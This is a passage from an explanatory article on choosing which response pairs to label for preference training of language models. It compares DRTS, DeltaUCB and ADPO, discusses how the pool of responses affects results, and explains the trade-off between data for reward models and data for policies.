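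Models trained by DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The method needs fewer labels but more generation, because every prompt still required thirty responses. Generating them for the full prompt set took about 600 hours of GPU time, compared with 32 for running the selection loop.

It's less clear how much the ensemble's uncertainty contributed. The rule in the fourth row pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and treats the larger model's response as the better one. It uses no labels and gave the highest DPO score. Melikidze and colleagues tried $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$ but not $\beta=0$, which would pair the responses with the highest and lowest mean rewards and might do just as well.

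The advantage over random pairs also depends on the training method. With SimPO, random pairs came within 1.5 points of DRTS and 1 point of DeltaUCB, while five SimPO runs differing only in random seed had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gap-seeking rules still got close to their best scores with far fewer labels.

Tuning inflated the main scores as well. Melikidze and colleagues chose each active rule's ensemble settings from 12 combinations, judged on the same benchmarks, while random selection had no such settings. When they repeated the procedure with five seeds, the average DPO gain was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, both still well ahead of random. The reward models' gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 from the single random run.

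### Which responses are available

Changing the pool of responses mattered about as much as changing the selection rule. In a separate test with DPO, DRTS gained 11.2 points with responses from all thirty models, 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, and only 1.7 with the fifteen largest. DRTS is designed to select pairs with large gaps in quality, and a pool of uniformly good responses contains few of them.

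This may limit the method when a language model learns from its own responses, as in Christiano and colleagues' original approach. Responses from one model are usually closer in quality than those from thirty models of very different sizes.

ActiveUltraFeedback also takes the prompts as given. Das and colleagues instead choose which prompts to label, and Melikidze and colleagues leave combining the two approaches to future work.

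### Asking only when the model is unsure

ADPO (active DPO), a 2024 method by Ji and colleagues, also takes the pairs as given and decides for each one whether to ask for a label. It is the practical counterpart of APPO, for which they proved a limit on the number of labels. ADPO asks for a label if the DPO rewards of the two responses differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction, called a *pseudo-label*.

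With a threshold of 1.3, the model labels a pair itself whenever it gives one response at least a 79% chance of winning. ADPO has no ensemble, so it also uses labels on pairs of equally good responses, as entropy selection does.

In the 2025 journal version, Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of 62,000 labelled pairs. The scores are averages over two tests of common-sense reasoning and one of truthfulness:

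| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 62.8 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 34,000 | 62.9 |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.9 |

Two other active methods scored 62.9 with 30,000 labels and 63.3 with 28,000. ADPO's lead over DPO came mostly from the truthfulness test, where it scored 7 points higher. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures general conversation, ADPO won 12.7% of comparisons with a reference model and DPO won 13.6%, after a correction for length.

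Most of ADPO's gain seems to come from the pseudo-labels rather than from better questions. Without them, ADPO only tied with DPO. The model pseudo-labeled about 44,000 pairs, and 76% of those labels agreed with the data set, so it trained on roughly 10,400 wrong labels. A calibrated model would have been right on more than 79% of the pairs, so this one was overconfident.

Using fewer labels also isn't evidence of better selection if ordinary DPO has already stopped improving at that number of labels. In the 2024 version of Ji and colleagues' paper, a DPO checkpoint saved after 35,700 labels averaged 58.6 over six benchmarks, and the model trained on all 62,000 averaged 58.7. ADPO without pseudo-labels used 38,000 to 43,000 labels and scored between 58.4 and 58.5, so taking the pairs in the order they came worked at least as well as selecting them.

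Full ADPO reached 59.0 in that test with 32,000 labels, but it did worse than DPO on maths, general knowledge and one test of common sense. When a lower threshold cut the labels to 16,000, ADPO's maths score fell to 20.4, below the untrained model's 27.9. The journal version keeps only three of the six benchmarks, the ones on which ADPO had led.

### Data for a reward model and data for a policy

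The pairs that improve a policy most under DPO do not always train a good reward model. Shen, Sun and Ton argue in *Active Reward Modeling* that data for a reward model should cover many kinds of response and consist of pairs whose rewards differ moderately.

A simple case shows why a moderate difference can be best. Suppose the reward is one feature of the response multiplied by an unknown weight, and the agent can choose pairs that differ by any amount in that feature. If $x$ is the resulting difference in reward and $p$ the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, the information that an answer gives about the weight is proportional to

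$$x^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

This value is 0.01 for a difference of 0.2, peaks at 0.44 for a difference of 2.4, and falls to 0.02 for a difference of 8. At the peak, the judge picks the better response 92% of the time. Answers are mostly noise when the difference is smaller, and almost entirely predictable when it is much larger.

DPO also trains the policy directly on the two responses in each pair. If both are excellent, training lowers the probability of one excellent response relative to the other, which helps little. If one is poor, training moves the model away from a response it should avoid, even when the label was easy to predict.

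Melikidze and colleagues' results show the conflict most clearly in two rules. Pairing the same large and small model every time gave the best DPO policy but by far the worst reward model. They attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to reward the large model's style instead of quality, much as a robot's reward model might learn to reward a low gripper. InfoMax barely improved the policy but gave a reward model about as good as one trained on random pairs.

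DRTS and DeltaUCB did well on both counts, so the conflict is avoidable. They look for large gaps but can draw on all thirty models, which keeps the data varied. This doesn't contradict Shen and colleagues, since the judge's 1-to-5 scale doesn't show how large the gaps are in Bradley–Terry terms. Selection reduced the number of pairs needed by much less for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the complete original data set. Policies needed at most 10,000 to beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

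A high benchmark score for a reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. In early experiments, Melikidze and colleagues used a leading reward model instead of their usual judge to label the pairs. The reward model scored 84% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74% for the judge, but the policies trained on its labels were significantly worse. They didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning on the reward models in their comparison, so we don't know which selection rule would work best for a system like UBP2, which learns a reward first and then acts on it.
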